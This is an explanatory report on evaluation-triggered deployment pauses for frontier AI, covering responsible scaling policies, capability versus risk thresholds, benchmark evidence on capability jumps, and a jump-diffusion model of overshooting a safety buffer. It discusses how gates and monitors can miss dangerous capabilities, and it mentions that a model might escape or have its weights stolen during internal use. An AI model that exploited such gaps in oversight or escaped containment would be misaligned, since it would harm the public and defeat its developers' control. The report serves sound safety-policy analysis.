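# Evaluation-triggered deployment pauses when AI capability can jump

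## What an evaluation-triggered pause is and what it promises

An evaluation-triggered deployment pause is a rule that some artificial intelligence (AI) developers have adopted to keep dangerous systems out of use. The developer tests each new model for a dangerous ability, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon. If the result reaches a level fixed in advance, the developer stops releasing or using the model until its safeguards are adequate for what it can do. Otherwise, work continues. The pause depends on evidence that danger is near, unlike a moratorium, which stops work whatever the tests find.

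Whether such a rule bounds the risk of harm depends on how capability grows. If capability grows slowly, testing can identify a model as a risk while it is still fairly harmless, but a sharp rise between two tests may produce a dangerous model before the next test.

### The parts of the rule

In an invented example, a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on a test of weapons-related biology. It judges that its current safeguards would be inadequate for a model that scores 80, and it decides to pause deployment of any model that scores 60 or more. The last model scored 45 and the new one scores 64. The developer holds the new model back, improves the filters that block dangerous conversations, and tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model). It releases the model once expert testers fail to get weapons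 advice out of it.

The trigger level is the evaluation score at which the rule requires a pause, here 60. The danger level is the capability at which existing safeguards no longer suffice, here 80. The buffer, B, is the 20 points between them. The check interval is the gap between two evaluations, measured either in time or in the growth of training compute, the amount of computation used to train the model. The response lag is the time from when a test detects a crossing to when exposure ends. Exposure means that someone could use the model for harm or steal its weights.

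At the check, the new model was 4 points above the trigger level, well within the buffer. A model that went from 45 to 85 in one step would have overshot the trigger by 25 points and landed above the danger level, even though the developer had followed its rule exactly.

### From responsible scaling policies to if-then commitments

The rule took its present form in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, asked each developer to state what level of capability it could handle with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or scaling up models until those protections improved. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since the rule would halt development only where tests found danger. It stipulated that the evaluations must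 be sufficiently accurate, and it expected voluntary commitments to fall short of containing the risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) quantified the rule in the same month. Anthropic committed to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the trigger level and the danger level. Suppose a model falls just short of the trigger level at one check. By the next check its effective compute has grown by a factor of 4, which leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the danger level. If training continues during the tests and the response lag that follows, both must end before effective compute grows by that factor.

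The calculation works only if dangerous capability rises in step with effective compute. In a jump, capability rises too fast for any check to fall within the rise, so a model could gain more within a single fourfold interval than a sixfold increase in compute normally brings. Anthropic did plan for the possibility that a model had already passed the next danger level during training. The company would lock down access to the weights and convene its leaders to decide whether to delete them.

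Also in September 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that when one developer's model failed its evaluations, other developers should pause work on similar models too. They left open where to set the threshold, because a pause is so intrusive that it should be rare, but missing a danger would defeat its purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, stated it in general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. In his main example, X is the ability to give a malicious novice a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He also explained that in practice a buffer usually exists because evaluators mostly set tasks easier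 than the dangerous act, so a model that fails them is probably far from dangerous. The buffer is the gap between passing the easier task and being able to carry out the dangerous act, and unlike in the invented case above, nobody can measure it on a scale.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Some of the commitments have since loosened. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a table of capability thresholds but presents the full industry-wide protections as recommendations that the company cannot commit to follow alone.

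### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The trigger level and the danger level are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold instead limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

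Capability is only a proxy for risk, because a model's danger also depends on how many capable attackers there are and how good the defences are. A risk threshold directly limits the harm that society cares about, but applying one requires an estimate of that harm, and for AI such estimates are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk and capability thresholds together. A company first states how much risk it would accept. It then traces the paths by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, finds the capability at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit, and uses that capability as the threshold for its everyday decisions.

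They also observed that companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely the harm was. This limits what a developer can promise with a pause. If the danger level was set without an estimate of likelihood, the developer can keep every model below it and still be unable to state the remaining probability of catastrophe.

### Gates and monitors

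A gate is an evaluation that a model must pass before anyone uses or releases it. A monitor is an evaluation that the developer repeats while the model is in use or in training. Which one the developer uses determines how much harm a jump in capability can do.

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights after training ends. Any jump in capability over the previous model has therefore already happened when the developer runs the gate test, before the public can use the new model. The model that went from 45 to 85 would fail the test and stay unreleased. For public use of a finished model, a jump of any size is harmless as long as the test detects it and the developer abides by the result.

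Some exposure begins before release, though. Anthropic separated deployment risks, which come from active use, from containment risks, which come from possessing a powerful model that might be stolen or escape during internal use. A check before release does not address containment risks, so the developer has to test during training. If capability jumps between two of those tests, the developer has a dangerous model without yet knowing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized one developer's commitment to halt only once a model passed the "Critical" level, because a model with critical capabilities and inadequate safeguards could exist before anyone detected it. In this report's terms, the trigger level equaled the danger level, so there was no buffer. The assessment called for a credible process for pausing earlier.

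A system can also become more capable after it has passed its evaluations and been released. Users may connect the model to new tools or fine-tune it (train a copy further on selected examples). They may also use more inference compute, so that the model works longer on each problem, or have many copies work together. For this reason, METR used "scaling" to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning. Anthropic added a test every three months to catch such gains, and warned that the capabilities of many models working together could be hard to predict.

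Sometimes a test misses a capability that the model already had. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment paper notes that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it under a different prompt or with different fine-tuning. For the public, discovering such an ability late is as bad as a jump after release. Anthropic promised that in such a case it would stop deployment to new customers and check existing uses for serious danger. It expected the buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

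*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed "limit evals" as a backstop for when capability advances quickly. These are the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model does well on such a test, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous ability, so the developer should act on the assumption that it may have it.

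Monitoring a deployed system always leaves some exposure, even with a perfect test. Suppose a developer tests the system every three months and needs one month to withdraw it. If the system is equally likely to cross the danger threshold at any point between tests, it will stay in use for an average of two and a half months after crossing it, and four months at worst.

### State hazard and step hazard

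State hazard is risk that accrues with each month a model of a given capability is in use, such as the chance that some user finds a way around its filters. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, which might turn out far more capable than its makers expected. It doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

Both kinds add up to a cumulative hazard, H. A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among those who have not yet had it. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the risk of falls, gives the standard conversion from H to a probability. The chance of getting through the whole period without the event is exp(−H), so the probability of the event is 1 − exp(−H). When H is small, the probability is nearly equal to H, so an H of 0.01 means a probability of about 1 percent. At H = 1, the probability is 63 percent. The nuclear limit of one in 10,000 per plant-year gives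 H = 0.004 for one plant over 40 years, or a probability of about 0.4 percent.

In an example with invented figures, a developer keeps models in use for 24 months at a state hazard of 0.002 a month and takes five steps to stronger models, each with a step hazard of 0.01. The hazards sum to H = 0.048 + 0.050 = 0.098, which gives a 9.3 percent probability of catastrophe. If the developer pauses for 12 months before the first step while its existing model stays on the market, H rises by 0.024 and, if nothing else changes, the probability rises to 11.5 percent. If the developer uses the year to halve all five step hazards, H falls by 0.025 to 0.097 and the probability falls to 9.2 percent, only slightly lower than without the pause.

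Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the same point about technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth*, arguing that halting technological development is perfectly safe only if no risky technology exists yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the monthly value of an AI pause as a gain, which depends on how fast safety knowledge grows, minus a deduction. The pause lowers cumulative hazard only where this balance is positive. A pause that takes the risky model out of use starts with an advantage because it directly reduces the state hazard.

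### Three meanings of "the rule bounds the risk"

People who say that a pause rule bounds the risk may be making any of three claims:

1. The never-exceed claim: capability never passes the danger level while a model is exposed.
2. The per-crossing claim: each time capability crosses a trigger level, the chance that it also passes the danger level while exposed is at most some stated figure.
3. The whole-course claim: the probability of catastrophe over the entire course of development stays below some stated figure.

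Early policy documents lean towards the never-exceed claim. METR wanted protections to stay ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have, and Anthropic intended to avoid "ever training a model that presents risks we aren't prepared to handle". To guarantee this, a developer needs a test that never misses and a buffer larger than the most capability can grow over the check interval, the test and the response lag combined. If jumps have no known upper limit, no developer can know how large that buffer must be.

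The per-crossing claim is weaker. It allows that a jump may exceed the buffer but limits the probability of this at each crossing, so a developer who makes the claim must know something about the sizes of jumps. It does not specify the number of crossings. With a limit of 1 percent and 20 independent crossings, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 percent. A breach need not cause a catastrophe. If one in ten did, the chance of catastrophe from these crossings would be about 2 percent.

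The whole-course claim matters most to the public, and a developer could fail to meet it while honouring the never-exceed claim. Safeguards that "suffice" may still leave a little risk. If the remaining risk were 0.0005 a month, 20 years without a single breach would still give H = 0.12 and a probability of 11 percent. A ceiling of 5 percent allows a total H of only 0.051, shared among all models and all years. Over an unlimited future, if the hazard stays above a fixed positive floor, the probability eventually exceeds any ceiling below 100 percent. The whole-course claim therefore needs safeguards that keep improving fast enough for total H to stay finite.

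## Does measured AI capability jump?

Published measurements differ on how much AI capability can rise between two checks. Indexes that combine many tests have risen fairly steadily, apart from a break in 2024, but scores on some single, demanding tasks have risen from near zero to above 50% within months.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues opened the debate with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, after which accuracy rose steeply. But Wei and colleagues also said that many abilities improve smoothly, while some get worse with size and others never rise above chance, a remark quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025).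 Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly too as developers scale up models, as *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the jump. An exact-match score gives credit only when the whole answer is right. A finer measure, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct token (a word or part of a word), picks up small improvements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which the sharp rise disappears when a finer measure replaces the exact-match score.

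This did not end the argument, because a network might also reorganise itself suddenly as it grows or trains, and then even a finely graded score would jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports such discontinuities in small models and likens them to the progress of the GPT series. The multi-hop reasoning paper also found results consistent with a phase transition, but it tested too narrow a range of models to be sure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the opposing view that larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt, and that later training in following instructions accounts for the remaining gains.

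### When only complete success counts

Suppose a task has 32 steps and a model must get every one right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is p^32. A model that is 90 percent reliable at each step finishes 3.4 percent of the time, rising to 19 percent at 95 percent reliability and 52 percent at 98 percent. An increase of 8 percentage points in per-step reliability therefore raises the completion rate about fifteenfold.

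Schaeffer's argument shows that someone with finer measurements could have predicted the change in outcomes, but it doesn't make that change any smaller. An attacker who wants control of a company's network has to complete every step. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore calculate the probability that an attack succeeds by multiplying the probabilities of its stages, each conditional on success in the earlier stages.

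Multiplying the success rates of an attack's stages can also hide progress. Anterola and colleagues note that AI mostly lowers the informational barriers to making a biological weapon, so even a large improvement there may achieve little while the physical work remains very difficult. In a hypothetical six-stage attack, five stages each succeed 90 percent of the time and one succeeds 1 percent of the time, so the overall chance of success is 0.6 percent. If a tool raises the weak stage to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to 30 percent. Until then, gains at the other five stages barely affect the overall chance.

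Still, the completion rate of a single unaided attempt can understate the potential for harm. An attacker who can fail without serious consequences can keep trying. Twenty independent attempts at 3.4 percent each give a 50 percent chance of at least one success, so the danger begins well before a typical attempt works. Partial ability is also useful to a skilled person, who may take over at the steps where the model fails. The all-or-nothing score fits best where the attacker has one chance and cannot repair the model's mistakes.

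### Forecasting a sudden gain

If the finer measurements improve smoothly, a developer might use them to predict the jump. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine tried a related method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller model size than usual. They could in some cases use the size of this shift to predict whether a model with up to four times the training compute would have the ability without the extra training. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the same factor of four as the interval between its checks. The method requires the developer to know in advance which ability to look for and to have suitable training material, which is a problem when the ability is building weapons.

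In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues found another obstacle to forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests. Whether a model picks the right answer depends partly on how much probability it gives to each wrong one, and those probabilities fluctuate as models grow. The score therefore can't be forecast from the probability of the right answer alone, even if that probability follows a smooth curve.

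How sudden a gain looks also depends on which models people test. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a hypothetical world in which people used only large models. Nobody there would know that smaller models lacked an ability, so nobody could call it emergent. Similarly, if a developer moves from one model size to a much larger one without testing sizes in between, even a gradual gain will look like a single step.

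### Step sizes on a general index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the record score rose 35.5 points in 22 steps, an average of 1.6 points each. The two largest steps came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The model o1-preview added 5.9 points in September 2024 and the full o1 added 6.2 that December, together about a third of the total rise.

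Not all of that third came from jumps, since ordinary growth would have raised the record during the same months. Subtracting that growth gives an illustrative correction. The two steps took a total of 180 days, counted from the previous record. At 6 points a year, roughly the pace before reasoning models, ordinary growth accounts for 3.0 of the 12.0 points and leaves 9.1 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). At 14 points a year, the pace since then, it accounts for 6.9 and leaves 5.1. If every other step counts as ordinary growth, the jump share (the fraction of long-run growth that comes from jumps) is between about 14 and 26 percent.

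The errors are large compared with the steps between models. Epoch's interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (127.3 to 137.5) overlaps its interval for o1-preview (132.4 to 141.8).

Most of the gain in measured capability from reasoning models came from faster growth, not from the initial jump. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. When o1-preview appeared, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. By June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162.0, while the non-reasoning line would have reached about 143.7 if extended. The initial jump therefore explains about a quarter of the 18-point gap, and the steeper slope explains the rest.

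Even the date of the break is uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90 percent acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. It also found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI then compared how well several candidate curves predicted data held back from the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

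In November 2026 the index may have left its trend again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's trend forecast for that month was about 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. The new score is at the upper edge of that interval, so by itself it is weak evidence of a jump. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched the score almost at once, according to the commentator Zvi in *AI #195*. Epoch has also changed the statistical model behind the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so the new record may not be exactly comparable with the old forecast.

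The record line also makes progress look smoother than it is for any one company. According to The Decoder, the lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. With so many companies taking the lead, each new record tends to be a small gain. But a pause rule applies to one company's models, which can improve in much larger steps. Meta's score rose 19.5 points, from 133.0 with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 to 152.6 with Muse Spark a year later, with no Meta model in between on Epoch's list. Google's rose 7.2 points from the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro that November. Both companies could have tested unreleased versions along the way, but outsiders saw a single step.

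### A simulated network attack and a puzzle test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues collected the results, which the table shows next to each model's score on Epoch's index. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Release | Epoch index | Average steps completed | Full completions |
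|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 149.6 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 155.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 155.9 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 158.6 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | not listed | 22 | 6 of 10 |

AISI first reported that Mythos Preview completed the task in 3 of 10 attempts, and later reported 6 of 10 from another evaluation. No model released before 2026 had completed it. Measured by full completions, the ability appeared within two months of Opus 4.6. But the average number of steps completed had been rising for much longer. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps in 2024, with a tenth of the token budget.

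The samples are small. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true completion rate as high as 31 percent. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good and had three successes between them, all three would be Mythos's about one time in ten. The later result, in which Mythos had all six successes, is much harder to explain by chance, since it would occur only about 0.5 percent of the time if the models were equally good.

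A simple calculation shows how much of this could come from steady improvement. It assumes that all 32 steps are equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then corresponds to 95.3 percent reliability per step and a 22 percent completion rate, while an average of 22 steps corresponds to 97.6 percent reliability and a 46 percent completion rate. Raising reliability per step by little more than two percentage points would therefore roughly double the completion rate, so results between 0 and 6 in 10 are not surprising. But the real steps are not equally hard. Anterola and colleagues report that models got stuck mainly on lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and on getting data out of the network. A model that learns to get past one of these obstacles could improve much more abruptly.

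Scores rose even more steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. The best score was 0.5 percent when ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 30.16 percent for that model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7 percent for Astra, more than double the Opus 5 score from 41 days earlier. Astra got that score on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. With another harness, it scored 99.9 percent on the same day.

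The rise looks steady when scores are converted to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)) for a score s, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The three scores become −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The first gain, of about 4.5, took around four months, and the second, of about 1.4, took six weeks, so both were roughly 1 a month. Three points from different companies cannot establish a trend, but they do show that whether a rise looks like a jump depends on the scale. The natural scale for a pause rule is harm, and nobody knows how a score on these puzzles translates into harm.

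### Where jumps come from

Some policies use training compute to decide when to test a model, so they could miss a jump in capability that comes with little added compute. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 18 times the training compute of GPT-4 and scored 11.8 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the same 11.8 points over the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only about 1.2 times the compute. The comparison is rough, because Epoch labels one of these compute estimates speculative and the others likely, and both companies had time to improve their methods and data. Still, someone forecasting from compute alone would have expected only a modest gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

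Such a forecast misses gains from new training methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, 25 days later. R1 needed about 6 percent more training compute in total and scored 6.7 points higher. Most of the difference came from post-training, the training a developer does after the main run. Effective compute should in principle capture such a gain, but a developer has to know how much a new method helps before adjusting for it, and it usually learns that by testing the model.

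A forecast from training compute also leaves out the gains that tools and longer running times can bring after training. On AISI's range, models did up to 59 percent better when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and Anterola and colleagues report no sign of a plateau. They therefore argue that a capability threshold must state its token budget. A model that never finishes the attack at 100 million tokens might finish it with more.

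AI-accelerated research could make all of these gains come faster. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) considers AI that triples the pace of software progress. If better algorithms previously halved the compute needed for a given result every year, they would now halve it every four months. Effective compute would then rise eightfold in a year with no additional chips. Better algorithms alone would use up the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy in about 10 months, instead of 31.

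Forethought proposes a pause, unless strong protections are in place, once a company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. This warning works only if the acceleration is gradual. A company that went from normal speed to triple speed almost at once would have little time to act at double speed. Forethought therefore adds a test of whether a model can do AI research tasks on its own. The test should be easy enough that a model which fails it is very unlikely to triple the pace. There are early reports that the doubling has happened. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) says that evaluators found a doubling at Anthropic, but this is a newsletter's summary and thin evidence. A doubling alone also wouldn't meet Forethought's condition, because AI must be a plausible cause.

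Compute-based forecasts are most accurate when a developer makes a familiar kind of model larger. In that case, the finer measures of performance tend to improve predictably, and the main uncertainty is at what scale an all-or-nothing score will start to rise sharply. These forecasts don't account for a new training method until someone has measured its effect, and they leave out the effects of added tools or running time altogether. Faster research also makes them unreliable, because it changes how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute.

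### From a smooth index to one dangerous capability

The average of many test scores can rise smoothly even when each score jumps. If 50 tests each went from 0 to 100 percent overnight, one test a week, their average would rise by 2 points a week for almost a year. Epoch's index is more elaborate than an average, but it also combines many tests, so it smooths out jumps to some extent.

Measures of how well a model predicts text are smoother still. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to pace progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is calculated from the cross-entropy loss, which Schaeffer's side of the debate found to be smooth. Because base models have not yet had post-training, their perplexity would leave out much of what separates R1 from V3.

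A model's general index score is a poor predictor of how far it gets in the network attack, which tests a dangerous skill. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day with almost the same index score, yet one averaged 16 steps and the other about 11. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 6 points higher than Opus 4.5 but got no further into the network. GPT-5.5 scored less than 3 points higher than GPT-5.3 Codex and got twice as far. Even within cybersecurity, skills can advance at different rates. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, while its lead in finding flaws is less clear.

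Effects outside the laboratory can be abrupt too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. The record on the public index rose by less than one point between April and June. Much of the spike in disclosures reflects defensive work, because Anthropic's partners were using the model to find and fix bugs, and the count also depends on how hard people looked.

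A developer can still use a smooth general index to estimate roughly when models will be strong enough for a dangerous ability to be plausible, and so by when testing for that ability should have begun. But the index is not a reliable guide to the size of the buffer. On this evidence, a rise of 3 points could mean 11 more steps of a network attack, and a rise of 6 could mean none. A developer that wants a buffer for network attacks would have to measure it with tests of network attacks. Counting the steps a model completes would give earlier warning than counting the attacks that succeed.

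## How a jump carries capability past the trigger

A developer may measure a buffer with the right tests and still make it too small to contain a jump. First-passage theory describes when and where a random path first reaches a given level. It gives the probability that a jump will exceed the buffer for any assumed pattern of growth.

The problem arises when a system's capability changes during deployment, since a check before deployment can stop a finished model however far it jumped in training. To isolate the effect of jumps, we assume that the developer measures capability continuously and without error, and can pause deployment immediately. The examples below are invented and measure capability in points on a single scale.

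### Steady growth and noise

Suppose first that capability rises by exactly 10 points a year. After t years it has reached

X(t) = x + μt,

where x is the starting level and μ = 10 is the rate of smooth growth. A system that starts 30 points below the trigger reaches it after three years, and the developer pauses it there. Capability never enters the buffer, so a buffer of one point would be enough.

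Real progress is less regular. Brownian motion, the standard mathematical description of continuous random movement, adds a noise term:

X(t) = x + μt + σW(t).

Changes in W over separate periods are independent and normally distributed, with variance equal to the length of the period, and σ scales them. With σ = 5, capability rises by an average of 10 points a year, with a standard deviation of 5. It can also fall for a while, as it might if a new version were worse than the old one at some task.

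The noise makes the crossing date unpredictable, but it doesn't affect the level at which the developer stops. A Brownian path is continuous, so it must touch the trigger before rising above it, and the developer pauses at that moment. *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous* (Merton, 1976) describes how, if share prices move continuously, an investor's extra risk from trading only at intervals shrinks to zero as the intervals get shorter. A developer facing only smooth growth and noise could likewise make the overshoot as small as it wanted by checking more often.

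### Adding jumps

Merton wanted to know what happens when prices also jump. He divided price changes into two parts. Ordinary news moves a price a little at a time, which he modelled with Brownian motion. Important news arrives at random moments and moves the price all at once. He modelled these arrivals as a Poisson process: in a very short period of length h, the chance of an arrival is about λh, regardless of what happened before, where λ is the average number of arrivals per year. The combination is a jump-diffusion. For capability it reads

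X(t) = x + μt + σW(t) + Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of jumps up to time t and each Y is the size of one jump. In AI, small improvements to data and algorithms would play the part of ordinary news, and a new training method might play the part of important news.

The main example leaves out the noise (σ = 0), keeps smooth growth at μ = 10 points a year, and adds an average of λ = 1 jump a year. Jump sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m = 5 points, so P(Y > y) = exp(−y/m). About 37 percent of jumps exceed 5 points, 13.5 percent exceed 10, and 1.8 percent exceed 20. Total mean growth is g = μ + λm = 15 points a year, and the jump share, λm/g, is one third.

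More frequent checks cannot rule out such jumps. The daily chance of a jump of more than 10 points is about 0.04 percent, which adds up to 13 percent over a year. Noise with σ = 5 typically moves capability by about a quarter of a point in a day, so a 10-point rise in one day from noise alone would be nearly 40 standard deviations.

A developer who looked only at yearly totals could mistake jumps for noise. In the main example, yearly growth has a mean of 15 points and a standard deviation of about 7.1. Smooth growth of 15 points a year plus Brownian noise with σ = 7.1 has the same mean and standard deviation, but never overshoots the trigger under continuous checks. Merton similarly warned option sellers that their large losses in a jump did not come from underestimating the variance, and that no finite variance in the pricing formula would have protected them.

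A path with jumps sometimes hits a level exactly and sometimes overshoots it (Kou and Wang, 2002, *First Passage Times of a Jump Diffusion Process*). If capability overshoots the trigger by more than B, the system is above the danger level before anyone could have known that it had crossed the trigger. An instant pause would end its use at that moment, though someone could still steal its weights. With a slower pause, the dangerous system stays in use for the entire response lag.

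### The chance of clearing the buffer

Without noise, a counting argument gives the chance of such an overshoot. Over a long time T, capability rises by about gT points and jumps about λT times. The trigger is a single level within that rise, and if growth began far below the trigger, it is equally likely to fall at any point relative to the jumps.

A jump of size Y overshoots the trigger by more than B only if the trigger lies in the first Y − B points of the jump. If Y is smaller than B, no position will do. The jumps together therefore cover λT times the average of max(Y − B, 0) points in which a trigger would be overshot by more than B. Dividing by the total rise, gT, gives the probability. The average of max(Y − B, 0) equals the area under P(Y > y) beyond B, so the result is

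P(overshoot > B) = (1/g) ∫_B^∞ λ P(Y > y) dy.

In 100 years of the main example, capability rises by 1,500 points and makes 100 jumps. About 13.5 of them exceed 10 points, by an average of 5 points each. These larger jumps include about 68 points at which a trigger would be overshot by more than 10, or 4.5 percent of the total rise.

For exponential jumps the integral is simple, and the formula becomes

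P(overshoot > B) = (λm/g) exp(−B/m),

or jump share times exp(−B/m). With a jump share of one third and a mean jump of 5 points, a 5-point buffer leaves a 12.3 percent chance of overshooting past the danger level. A 10-point buffer leaves 4.5 percent and a 17.5-point buffer 1.0 percent. These are the figures a developer would need for the per-crossing claim. They are not probabilities of catastrophe.

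Jumps that cross the trigger are larger than average because a longer jump is more likely to span it. In the example, the average jump is 5 points, but the average jump across the trigger is 10 points, with half of it above the trigger. Kou and Wang prove the underlying property, which follows from the exponential distribution being memoryless. If capability is 3 points below the trigger when a jump begins, and the jump exceeds 3 points, the excess has the same distribution as a new jump. The same holds from any starting distance, so when a jump crosses the trigger, the overshoot always averages 5 points.

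The formula has no separate term for speed. If smooth growth and the frequency of jumps both double, g doubles but the chance of clearing a 10-point buffer stays at 4.5 percent. Under continuous checks, that chance depends only on the mix of smooth growth and jumps and on the size of the jumps, though speed does matter once there are gaps between checks. If jumps become twice as frequent while smooth growth stays the same, the chance rises to 6.8 percent. If they become twice as large instead, it rises to 18.4 percent. Both changes raise the jump share to one half, but larger jumps are also more likely to clear the buffer.

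Kou and Wang's exact solution also covers noise and a start near the trigger. For upward jumps only, it replaces the jump share with

(1 − 1/(mβ)) × (1 − exp(−βb)),

where b is the starting distance below the trigger and β is the positive solution of (μ + σ²β/2)(β − 1/m) = λ. With no noise and a distant start, this is just the jump share. With σ = 5 and a distant start, a jump makes the crossing 27 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, and the chance of clearing a 10-point buffer falls from 4.5 to 3.7 percent. Noise helps a little because a path that wavers near the trigger has more chances to touch it.

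Starting near the trigger also lowers the chance of a large overshoot. From 2 points below, smooth growth reaches the trigger in about ten weeks, usually before any jump arrives. Without noise, the chance of exceeding a 10-point buffer is 2.0 percent from that start. From 10 points below, it is 4.3 percent, close to the figure for a distant start. Starting close helps only if the developer would detect the crossing and stop at once.

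### Thin and heavy tails

So far, very large jumps have been rare enough that a modest buffer could handle most of them. If jumps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 points, which has a thin tail, every additional 11.5 points of buffer cuts the risk by a factor of ten. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a very large jump falls more slowly than exponentially as jump size increases.

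Suppose jumps still arrive once a year and still average 5 points, but now P(Y > y) = (1 + y/5)^−2. Most jumps are smaller than before. The median is 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the exponential distribution, and 11 percent exceed 10 points, compared with 13.5 percent. But 0.8 percent exceed 50 points, which happens for only about one in 22,000 exponential jumps. The overshoot formula gives

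P(overshoot > B) = (1/3) / (1 + B/5).

A 10-point buffer now leaves an 11.1 percent chance of an overshoot past the danger level. Reducing this to 1 percent takes a buffer of about 162 points, nearly 11 years of growth at 15 points a year. The probability of a jump of more than y points falls roughly as 1/y², but the probability of an overshoot of more than B points falls only roughly as 1/B. It falls more slowly because larger jumps are more likely to cross the trigger and land further above it when they do.

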